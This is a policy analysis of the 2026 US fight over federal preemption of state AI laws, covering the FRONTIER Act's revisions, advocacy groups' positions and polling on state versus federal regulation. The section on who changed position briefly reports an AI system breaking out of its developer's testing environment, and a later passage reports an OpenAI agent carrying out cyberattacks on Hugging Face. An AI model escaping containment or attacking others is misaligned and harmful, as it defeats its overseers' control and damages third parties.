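The draft preserved most child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws and put substantial duties on frontier developers, but some critics misdescribed it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that it "trades away" such laws "for nothing in return."

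Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, made a better argument. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The draft came close to meeting that test on frontier safety but failed it on training data and watermarks.

The right was also divided over the draft. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported. NetChoice, a technology trade association, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. Days before the draft appeared, Trump had signed an order setting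 up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments. On July 23, they and the same four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It revised the frontier safety part of the draft and left out the rest, including provisions on AI education and a requirement that employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

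| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Any law specifically regulating the development of AI models | Laws on frontier AI that concern catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
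| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Audits every six months, ending after three years | Yearly compliance audits; for the very largest developers, continuing assessment with reports at least every six months |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

According to the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's override of state laws is meant to match what the bill regulates. It is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It leaves in place state laws on children and on the use of AI, as well as states' rules for their own AI purchases. California's laws on training data and watermarks would probably survive, because neither deals with catastrophic risk.

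The federal duties also became stronger. The 72-hour deadline matches those of New York and Illinois and is stricter than California's. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one. Companies that defied such an order could owe up to $10 million a day. As far as the sponsors' comparison shows, no state law at issue in the debate gave a governor a comparable power. The bill would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds.

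The sponsors presented the bill differently to each side. Trahan promised "commonsense transparency and independent oversight," while Rep. Jay Obernolte emphasized "clear rules of the road" for developers in his office's release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the release, the bill would also set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state laws. Both descriptions were accurate for the three subjects the bill covered, but a company that disliked Colorado's rules on automated decisions or Utah's on chatbots would have gained nothing from it.

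The override of state laws would begin before much of the federal system existed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, the outside organizations that assess the very largest companies. Those companies would then have up to a year after Commerce licensed a verifier with room for new clients. If Commerce took the full 180 days and then immediately licensed one, a company could wait until about 18 months after enactment. A longer delay is quite likely, since Commerce had already missed Trump's deadline for listing burdensome state laws.

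The bill's thresholds are another weakness. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the official in charge could raise that number by rule but not lower it. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Who changed position

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, made the clearest switch from opposition to support. It had opposed the June draft because the override would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing. By mid-September it had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which its lawyer Nicholas Garcia called "the best proposal (so far)." Trahan's office attributed the change to the act's narrower override, which let states keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

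AI safety groups also shifted their positions, with reservations. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned against the moratorium, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. Charlie Bullock, who had co-written a critical analysis of the 2025 moratorium's wording, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies outside auditing, wanted to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

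A sponsor's office selects quotations that flatter its bill, so this list is weak evidence of how many groups agreed, but it does show that the bill appealed to people with different aims. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, liked it because it would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone." Alliance for a Better Future, which one guide to AI politics describes as an ally of the industry's main super PAC, also praised it.

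The timing complicates the comparison with June. The week the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Several endorsements mention recent incidents. Some groups might therefore have accepted an override in late July that they would have refused in early June. Public Knowledge, however, gave the scope of the override as its reason.

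ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the most detailed case for withholding support. Carson welcomed the revisions but objected that the override would take effect at once while the verification market "will take years to set up." He also complained that the override would never expire, and that loose drafting might extend it to state laws on harms to patients and consumers. The complaint about permanence has some force, but he had also opposed the June draft, whose override would have lasted only three years, so a time limit alone would not have satisfied him.

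ARI also faulted the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which is slightly too strong. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident to the Commerce Department, though the department would have to review only the reports from companies. An employee who wanted to report a broken safety promise, rather than an incident, would have no channel for it and no protection from being fired.

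Carson's deepest objection was that the bill would let a company initially decide whether to release a dangerous model. The company would judge whether it had reduced the model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Verifiers would review that judgment for the largest companies, and the government could intervene in an emergency. No state frontier law requires a company to get permission before release either, so the objection is more an argument for a stronger bill than for keeping the state laws.

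Labor and civil-rights groups, which had ruled out any preemption language in a July letter to House Democrats, did not follow Public Knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would have left alone their laws on hiring, monitoring and discrimination, but it would have done nothing for workers or tenants. They may also have worried that even a narrow first override would make a broader one easier to pass.

### Would a bargain have been better in 2025?

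AI safety advocates had argued over such a trade since the autumn of 2025, before any of these bills existed. Dean Ball, who was then joining the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, proposed exchanging preemption for a federal version of SB 53. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, supported the idea but wanted more on safety, with at least some testing of models before release or light regulation of the companies that build them. In return, safety advocates would accept preemption on frontier safety and on other issues where state laws were likely to form a burdensome patchwork.

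His case rested on a prediction that as AI entered ordinary life, voters would worry about jobs and children, and the coalition against preemption would grow stronger without caring any more about catastrophic risk. He expected the groups opposed to a moratorium to disagree about which laws to pass. Safety advocates might get a clause into a bill on chatbots or layoffs, but other members of the coalition would drop it if that helped win a vote.

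Leicht thought money made this worse. Leading the Future, a super PAC financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had started with $100 million. He thought it could frighten lawmakers away from safety groups, because few voters would notice, but not from parents or unions, whose concerns were more popular. He expected the industry to lose ground too, and thought this gave both sides a reason to settle before the 2026 midterms.

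Ball and Leicht's deal would have required safety advocates to abandon allies who had helped them defeat the moratorium. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, thought this would confirm critics' view of them as conniving and leave them without partners in every later fight. He also doubted that the deal could pass. Supporters of preemption had failed to find 50 Senate votes for the moratorium, and a new bill would need 60. He argued that each exemption that won a Democrat would lose a Republican, so no version of the bill could get enough votes.

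Hashim proposed a limited trade in which federal rules on frontier transparency, perhaps with testing, would preempt state laws on only those subjects.

The FRONTIER Act is close to what Hashim proposed, and its reception supports his view of the coalition's politics. The June draft, which had a broader override, lost most of the coalition at once. The July bill split the coalition without requiring anyone to give up another group's laws. Leicht himself called the July bill "actually worth going for." The open process also worked better than he had expected. He had advised negotiators to work privately until a deal was nearly certain, but Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, drew heavy criticism, and won Public Knowledge's support by rewriting it in public.

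Congress has not proved either Hashim or Leicht right. Hashim predicted that a narrow trade could pass, but it has not. Leicht predicted that dramatic incidents would not create enough pressure for frontier rules. On September 16, after an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House told House leaders to act "before true catastrophes occur." Their letter appears in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The incidents raised frontier safety on Congress's agenda but had not yet produced a law.

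A broader deal in 2025 might have given the country federal frontier rules before those incidents. It would also have blocked some state laws that parents and workers wanted, and Hashim's arithmetic suggests that it would have failed anyway. The defense-bill attempt that winter gives his view some support, because it failed even after an industry ally had endorsed a more generous framework.

### From a ceiling to a floor

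In October Cantwell put forward her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) responded for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only as "a unifying, preemptive statute." He wrote that anything less would preserve a "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" patchwork. Supporters of this view accept federal safety rules in exchange for uniformity, but see no benefit in federal rules that leave stricter state laws in force.

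In July, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, she published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption" instead.

If the federal rules were only a floor, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would remain in force wherever they are stricter. A company that had an incident in California would have to report it within the federal deadline of 72 hours instead of the state's 15 days. Illinois could keep its audits while Commerce was still licensing verifiers, which would remove the gap that worried AVERI and ARI. States could also extend their rules to models below the federal threshold.

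The change would address the strongest objections to the July bill but sharply reduce its benefit to the industry. Companies would have to comply with the federal rules and then check whether California, New York or Illinois required anything more. Obernolte's office had listed preventing a patchwork of state laws among the bill's purposes in its July release, so the revision also puts the Republican side of the partnership at risk. Trahan could ask for more after the election because the next Congress would be friendlier to her party, but any bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

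Democratic Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah have outlined another bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Beyer and Jacobs had signed the September letter. Maloy's involvement is notable because the White House had stopped a Republican frontier bill in her state's legislature earlier in the year.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

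None of these proposals has become law. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full Great American AI Act, which remains a discussion draft. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no further action in September, when the ten members wrote to complain that bipartisan bills were waiting.

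Congress is very unlikely to meet the White House's end-of-December deadline for a national law. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Whoever reintroduces the FRONTIER Act will have to choose between the July version, which gives companies one set of frontier rules, and the November version, which lets states add to them.

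## What do polls say about blocking state AI laws?

Among both Trump and Harris voters, more people oppose than support a law that only stops states from regulating AI. But when pollsters ask who should write the rules for AI, more people in both groups choose the federal government than the states. A voter can want national rules and still object to Congress blocking state rules before it has written its own. Polls are much less consistent on whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than the national ones.

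### Who asked, and what they asked

Opponents of preemption commissioned most of the polls. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey by Echelon Insights, published a week after the House passed the moratorium. YouGov conducted the surveys for the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) and its November follow-up, *Poll*. Tavern Research did the fieldwork for Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), and Morning Consult did it for Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors regulating AI.

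TechNet, a network of technology executives, hired Morning Consult in June and November 2025 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Politico and Fox News, which had less reason to want a particular answer, asked which institutions should regulate AI but did not mention preemption. Politico's *Poll* is from May 2026, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News survey from December 2025.

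The figures below are percentages. A dash marks a figure that the sponsor's published summary leaves out.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates and sample | What voters had to answer | All voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media; Echelon Insights | May 2025; 1,022 voters | Whether the budget bill should preempt state AI regulation for ten years | 59 oppose | Republicans: 50 oppose, 31 support | — |
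| TechNet; Morning Consult | June 3–4, 2025; 2,056 registered voters | Preference for a single national policy on developing AI models, after hearing the options | 76 single policy | — | — |
| Institute for Family Studies; YouGov | June 18, 2025; 763 people who voted in 2024 | View of "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55 oppose, 18 support, 27 unsure | Trump voters: 44 oppose, 23 support, 33 unsure | Harris voters: 65 oppose, 14 support, 20 unsure |
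| Institute for Family Studies; YouGov | November 2025; about 1,000 people | View of "Congress adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block state AI regulation | 57 oppose, 19 support, 24 unsure | Trump voters: 43 oppose, 25 support, 32 unsure | Harris voters: 70 oppose, 14 support |
| TechNet; Morning Consult | November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71 single, 29 states; asked again later, 75 single, 25 states | Republicans: 76 single, second time | Democrats: 72 single, second time |
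| Demand Progress; Tavern Research | November 24–25, 2025; 2,257 likely voters | Whether states should "be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence" | 52 yes, 35 no, 12 unsure | Republicans: 47 yes, 41 no | Democrats: 57 yes, 30 no |
| Fox News; Beacon Research and Shaw & Company Research | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28, states 26, Congress 24, president 11 | — | — |
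| Tech Oversight; Morning Consult | December 17–19, 2025; 1,800 registered voters | Whether states should have "the ability to pass laws regarding AI" or be "prohibited from passing laws on AI" | 57 ability, 24 prohibited, 18 unsure | — | — |
| Politico | May 2026 | Who should set the rules on AI | — | Trump voters: 59 federal government, 24 states | Harris voters: 51 federal government, 27 states |
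| AIPI | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Whether states may regulate AI, may not, or may "until Congress passes federal legislation" | 20 may, 16 may not, 50 until Congress acts | Republicans: 20 may, 20 may not, 47 until Congress acts | Democrats: 19 may, 16 may not, 54 until Congress acts |

TechNet's figure and the Institute for Family Studies' results barely changed between June and November 2025, although the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium during that period. Since voters' views were fairly steady, most of the disagreement between the polls must come from the questions pollsters asked.

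### How sure is the result for Trump voters?

Opponents of preemption often cited the Institute for Family Studies' June 2025 poll as proof that Trump's own voters were against it. The institute did not say how many of the 763 respondents had voted for him. In the poll, 44 percent of Trump voters, 65 percent of Harris voters and 55 percent of the whole sample opposed the moratorium. The overall figure is about halfway between the other two, so the two groups must have been about the same size, with roughly 380 Trump voters.

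Opposition among all Trump voters was probably between 39 and 49 percent, and support between about 19 and 27 percent. These ranges come from the usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people asked. For opposition, p is 0.44 and n is 380, which gives a margin of about 5 percentage points. Opponents led supporters by 21 points, and the margin of error on that lead is about 8 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

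This calculation assumes a random sample. YouGov draws on people who have volunteered to take online surveys and weights their answers to match the population, which usually adds to the error. A margin of about 6 points would be more realistic, and the lead would still hold.

In the institute's June poll, 44 percent of Trump voters opposed the moratorium and a third had no opinion. In November, 43 percent rejected preemption, although the institute introduced that poll by saying that "majorities across parties, ages, and income levels" did. The one-point change is too small to be meaningful. The institute published the November results three days after Trump demanded a federal standard, but some respondents may have answered before he did, so the poll may not fully show how his demand affected opinion.

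In Common Sense Media's poll, Republicans opposed the moratorium 50 to 31, with fewer undecided. Opposition rose to 68 percent when Echelon added the argument that blocking state laws could weaken protections for children online. And 78 percent of Republicans agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that states should not have to sit out "a full decade." They were responding to questions that gave a reason for only one side, and hardly any of them changed their minds about preemption during the survey.

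### Two polls in one week

The clearest evidence on how wording affects results comes from two polls taken in late November 2025, when House leaders were trying to put preemption in the defense bill. Morning Consult interviewed voters for TechNet from November 22 to 24, and Tavern Research did so for Demand Progress on November 24 and 25. TechNet (2025) reported that 75 percent of voters wanted a single national AI policy, while Demand Progress' *Poll* (2025) reported that voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight a ban on state laws. The surveys' margins of error, 2 and 2.4 points, are too small to explain the difference.

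| Stage of the survey | Demand Progress | TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| Leading up to the main question | Whether voters trust AI companies on safety, whether the companies have too much influence, and whether Washington will regulate too little | Who is winning the AI race, how worrying a Chinese lead would be, and whether a single national standard would keep US companies competitive |
| Main question | States should be allowed to make their own AI laws: 52 yes, 35 no | Single national policy 71, 50 state policies 29 |
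| "Not sure" as an answer | Yes, chosen by 12 percent | Not offered |
| Federal rules alongside state rules | National minimum that states may exceed 53, single standard that they may not exceed 34 | National standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents": 70 agree, 13 disagree |
| Final version | States may add rules even after a federal standard: 56 yes, 31 no | Single national policy 75, 50 state policies 25 |

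Both groups primed their respondents before asking about state laws. Demand Progress first asked five questions about trust and regulation, and 70 percent of voters had just said they distrusted technology companies on safety. TechNet's voters had just considered the possibility of losing the AI race to China.

The main questions then described different choices. Demand Progress told voters that a bill in Congress would prevent states from passing AI laws, and did not mention any federal rules that might replace them. This fairly described what House leaders were considering. TechNet asked voters to choose between one national policy and 50 separate ones, so the national policy was the only alternative for voters who disliked having 50. The number 50 and the word "mandating" both make the state option sound chaotic. TechNet also asked about "development" policy, which some people may have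 taken to mean promoting the industry instead of regulating it.

TechNet's main question asked voters to choose between one national policy and 50 state policies. It had no "not sure" option, so voters without an opinion had to pick a side, which raised both totals. On the question just before it, 12 percent of voters had no opinion, and on several others about a fifth had none.

TechNet's main question did not specify whether states could add to a single national policy. Voters who chose that policy could have had in mind a federal floor, a ceiling, or simply a law that Congress should already have passed. Demand Progress later asked about state additions directly, and its results are compatible with TechNet's. Of the voters who answered, 53 percent wanted a national minimum that states could exceed, and 34 percent wanted a single standard with no additions. Together, 87 percent wanted a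 national standard, more than TechNet found. TechNet's respondents also agreed, by 70 to 13, that national standards could leave states some room.

TechNet asked its main question again after voters had considered a long series of statements in favor of national rules, covering the effects of state laws on startups, jobs, national security and competition with China. The share choosing a single national policy rose only from 71 to 75 percent. Either the first question had already won over almost everyone who could be won over, or the arguments were not very persuasive. On the supporters' best point, voters agreed by 60 to 23 percent that states like California or Texas should not control AI development for the rest of the country.

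A month later, Tech Oversight hired the same pollster and got the opposite result. Morning Consult gave voters a reason for each side, either that states could address "local needs and concerns" or that companies could avoid a patchwork of laws. Voters favored state laws 57 to 24. This poll was also slanted, since the previous question was about technology executives dining with Trump, and the poll described his December order as restricting states from enacting AI laws, which the order could not do. But Morning Consult used the same methods for both polls, and opinion is unlikely to have reversed in four weeks, so the questions must have produced most of the difference.

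### Press releases that outran the questions

Sponsors also overstated some of their results when they announced them. TechNet reported that 68 percent of voters thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. Those voters had actually agreed that such authorities "should not set national security standards," a power no state claims. The same statement also said that states may lack the expertise to find security flaws, so voters could not agree with one part and reject the other.

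The same announcement said Americans overwhelmingly preferred Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities," to lead on AI. Morning Consult had let respondents choose Congress, the president or someone else, but had not listed the states by name. Congress got 49 percent.

Demand Progress made a different mistake. It claimed that 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose preemption. According to the poll's results, Tavern Research put that question only to the 747 people who had identified themselves as Democrats, so the "independents" must have been self-described Democrats whom the pollster classified as independents. They were probably about a tenth of the group, since 70 percent of those it classified as Democrats and 71 percent of everyone asked gave that answer. The 79 percent figure is not a reliable measure of independent voters' views in general.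 The 70 percent figure for Democrats is more reliable, though the question told respondents that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill.

The Institute for Family Studies counts a September 2025 survey among its polls on preemption. The survey asked voters whether Congress should put child-safe chatbots ahead of legislation to "advance and subsidize the AI industry, such as preemption," and they chose child safety by 9 to 1. Many were presumably rejecting subsidies or just putting children first, and a voter who supported preemption but also wanted safer chatbots could have given the same answer.

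### One government or both

Politico's poll result appears to favor preemption, and it is the best evidence supporters have. Politico was not promoting a campaign, and both Trump voters (by 35 points) and Harris voters (by 24) preferred federal rules to state rules, a ratio of about two to one or more in each group.

But someone who thinks Washington should set the rules may still want states to act until it does. Politico's question also asked people to choose between the two levels of government, while 73 percent of voters in Common Sense Media's poll wanted both to regulate AI. In May 2026, Fox News let people rate each institution separately. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54 percent wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51 percent wanted the federal government to, and 39 percent wanted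 states to.

The earlier Fox News poll shows how much the results depend on the answers offered. It listed Congress and the president separately, and the states beat Congress, 26 percent to 24. Congress and the president together had 35 percent, so "the federal government" would probably have come first if Fox had offered it as a single answer. These two polls deserve some extra weight because Fox's pollsters drew names at random from a national voter file and interviewed most people by phone.

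Voters may also distinguish between regulating how AI is developed and regulating how it is used. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, report that 62 percent of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. TechNet asked only about development. A voter could easily want national rules for how companies build AI models and state rules for how employers use them, which is roughly the division that the governors proposed in November 2026. However, few respondents probably gave the word "development" that much thought.

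### Do voters care which government has the power?

Political scientists have found that Americans' views on state and federal power often depend on the policy in question. People may say in general that they trust their state more than the federal government, but on a particular policy they tend to favor whichever is more likely to give them the outcome they want. Scholars call this situational federalism. For example, a voter might want the federal government to leave state marijuana laws alone but override state abortion laws. Republicans have usually supported state power more than Democrats have, but their support tends to weaken when a Republican is president.

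If this is how people think about AI, Harris voters had an easy choice in 2025, because they wanted regulation, the states were providing it, and Trump controlled the federal government. They opposed the moratorium by 65 to 14. Republicans had a harder choice. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis, et al., 2025) reports that 54 percent of them wanted strict regulation of AI in April 2025, which was a reason to side with the states, but their own party controlled the federal government and wanted preemption.

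Polls by Demand Progress suggest that Republicans' views on blocking state AI laws depended on whether the question mentioned the parties. When first asked whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, Republicans said yes, 47% to 41%. Demand Progress later described the defense-bill plan as a fight between Republicans and Democrats and gave each party's argument. Republicans then sided with their party, 44% to 32%, and Democrats sided with theirs, 65% to 16%. The gap between the parties' margins grew from 21 points on the first question to 61 on the second.

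The Institute for Family Studies had asked about the same plan a few days earlier without naming a party, and Trump voters opposed it 43 to 25. The comparison is not a clean test of party labels, because the later Demand Progress question also introduced national security and asked about legislative procedure, and about 400 of the 2,257 respondents had stopped answering by then. Still, the swing is large, so the Republican opposition in these polls could shrink quickly in a partisan fight.

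The poll closest to an experiment was Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 people, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, such as limiting state regulation, and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned the party and position at random, so differences between the groups' answers should reflect the candidate's party or position rather than differences between the respondents.

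In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican-leaning voters favored them. Situational federalism predicts this split. A Republican in Tennessee has a Republican legislature to protect, while one in California might welcome a federal law that stops Democrats in Sacramento from regulating AI. The blue-state result probably rests on fewer people, since the study concentrated on red states. The authors oppose preemption, but their finding that Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported it helps their case less than their institute's other polls do.

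Those polls and the experiment measured different things. Telling a pollster that you oppose a policy is easier than abandoning a candidate over it. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about their own votes "with a grain of salt." The same caution applies to Demand Progress' finding that 46 percent of voters would be less likely to support a member of Congress who backed preemption, while 30 percent would be more likely.

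Trump's most committed supporters also seem to trust the federal government more while he runs it. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 36 percent of voters had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 57 percent of MAGA supporters. The MAGA movement has long distrusted the federal government, so its members were probably thinking of the president when they answered.

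Situational federalism does not easily explain why Harris voters preferred federal rules to state rules by 51% to 27% in May 2026, when Trump controlled the federal government and its framework was weaker than several states' laws. If they had simply favored the government more likely to regulate, they would have chosen the states. They may have been describing who should write the rules in a better-run country. Democrats have long preferred national regulation, and some of that preference evidently remains even when it is inconvenient. Overall, the results fit situational federalism fairly well, especially among Republicans, but voters in both parties also seem to genuinely believe that a national technology needs national rules.

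### Would a federal law be enough?

If most voters care more about having rules than about who writes them, a federal law should reduce opposition to preemption. AIPI's question is the most useful on this point because it did not force people to choose between a national policy and state laws. In June 2026, when no federal law existed, 50 percent of voters would let states regulate until Congress passed one, and another 20 percent would let them regulate without that condition. So 70 percent were against stopping the states at that time, but 66 percent either wanted to stop them then or would accept it once Congress acted. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

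AIPI did not specify what kind of law Congress would pass. Some of the 50 percent who chose this answer would presumably want state rules back if the federal law were minimal. Others may have chosen it because it sounded like a compromise between the other two answers.

Demand Progress found much more support for keeping state power. It asked voters to suppose that Congress had passed a federal standard with transparency requirements for large AI companies, and 56 percent still wanted states to be able to add their own rules. The wording made this easy to accept, since states could do so "if they want to." Depending on the question, between a fifth and a little over half of voters want states to keep their power after Congress has legislated. That range is too wide to be much help to members of Congress choosing between a federal floor and a ceiling.

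Republicans' views were especially unclear. In Demand Progress' survey, they preferred a single standard that states may not exceed, 46% to 38%, but on the next question, about the transparency standard, they favored letting states add rules, 44% to 40%. Few people can have changed their minds between the two questions. The wording may have shifted the result in this nearly evenly divided group, because the second question called the federal standard a "minimum" only in the answer that favored the states.

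None of these pollsters asked voters to compare overrides of state AI laws that differed only in whether they came with a strong federal law, a weak one, or none.

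## Has support for AI oversight lasted in both parties?

Judging by repeated surveys, support for regulating AI has lasted in both parties. Pollsters who asked the same questions more than once between March 2024 and July 2026 found no clear drop in demand for rules on AI companies. Republicans want new rules less strongly than Democrats do, and the parties now differ more in how much they trust the federal government to regulate AI. Trump's most committed supporters split evenly when a pollster asks them to choose between safety and beating China.

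These polls concern AI regulation in general. A voter can want more of it without having a settled view on preemption.

### Telling a change from noise

The best recent series comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one of 1,330 adults from February 17 to March 20 and one of 1,320 from June 16 to July 19. Both asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and both asked about building data centers nearby. The figures are percentages.

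| Group | "Too little" regulation, Feb.–Mar. | "Too little" regulation, June–July | Oppose local data centers, Feb.–Mar. | Oppose local data centers, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65 | 68 | 49 | 61 |
| Democrats | 77 | 80 | 57 | 69 |
| Independents | 61 | 61 | 51 | 53 |
| Republicans | 53 | 58 | 39 | 54 |

Sampling error affects both surveys, so the margin of error on a change between them is wider than the margin on either poll alone. For two random samples, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂), where p is the share giving an answer and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. With p at 0.66 and the two Annenberg samples, the margin is 3.6 points, so chance alone could have produced the three-point rise in the share answering "too little."

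Weighting makes each Annenberg sample only as precise as a random sample of about 790 people, which raises the margin of error on the change to about 4.7 points. Before rounding, the share rose by 2.5 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg surveyed both times, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a range from −0.3 to +7.1. Demand for regulation may have grown slightly and almost certainly did not fall by much.

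The Republican figures are less certain because each survey included only about 510 Republicans. The margin of error on a change between the surveys is about 8 points, so the rise from 53 to 58 percent doesn't establish that Republicans want more regulation than before. The first survey ended on March 20, the day the White House sent Congress its framework for a light national standard. But the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little did not drop over the next three months, when they had time to hear the administration's case.

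These surveys could detect a real shift in opinion, and they showed Republicans turning against part of the AI industry in 2026. Over the same four months, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points among all adults and 15 among Republicans, well beyond the margin of error. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Annenberg research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. called the increase "a dramatic move over a relatively short period of time."

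Demand for AI rules could also fall as more people use AI, since people often worry less about a technology once they use it. Chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though Pew changed its question slightly in between. So far the effect on demand for rules looks small. In the summer survey, 63 percent of people who used AI many times a month or more said the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who had not used it at all.

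### Specific rules, 2024 to 2026

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has a longer series of surveys. The program briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking what they think, and experts on each side review the material. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, which repeated questions from March 2024.

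| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI that decides on matters such as hiring, loans or benefits pass a government test before use | 81 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Let the government audit such AI and order fixes | 77 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Make companies tell the government, on request, how they trained it | 72 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 80 | 83 | 78 |
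| Require labels on deepfakes shared publicly | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
| Work for a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 81 | 74 | 75 | 77 |

Only support for a weapons treaty fell by clearly more than sampling error, and that proposal concerns armies rather than companies. On the five domestic rules, Republicans were at least as favorable as Democrats. In several rows, both parties are above the overall figure because independents were less favorable. The survey came shortly after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which the program describes as opposing regulation.

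Respondents supported these rules after hearing arguments on both sides. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against testing and audits convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. Support would probably be lower among voters who had not been briefed, but the program used the same procedure both times, so the comparison over time is fair.

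Agreement varied more by where people lived than by party. Support for government testing was 74 percent in the most Republican states and 85 percent in the most Democratic ones, with each group of states home to a quarter of respondents. A Republican senator from a heavily Republican state would face a somewhat less supportive public than the national Republican figure suggests, though a large majority would still favor testing.

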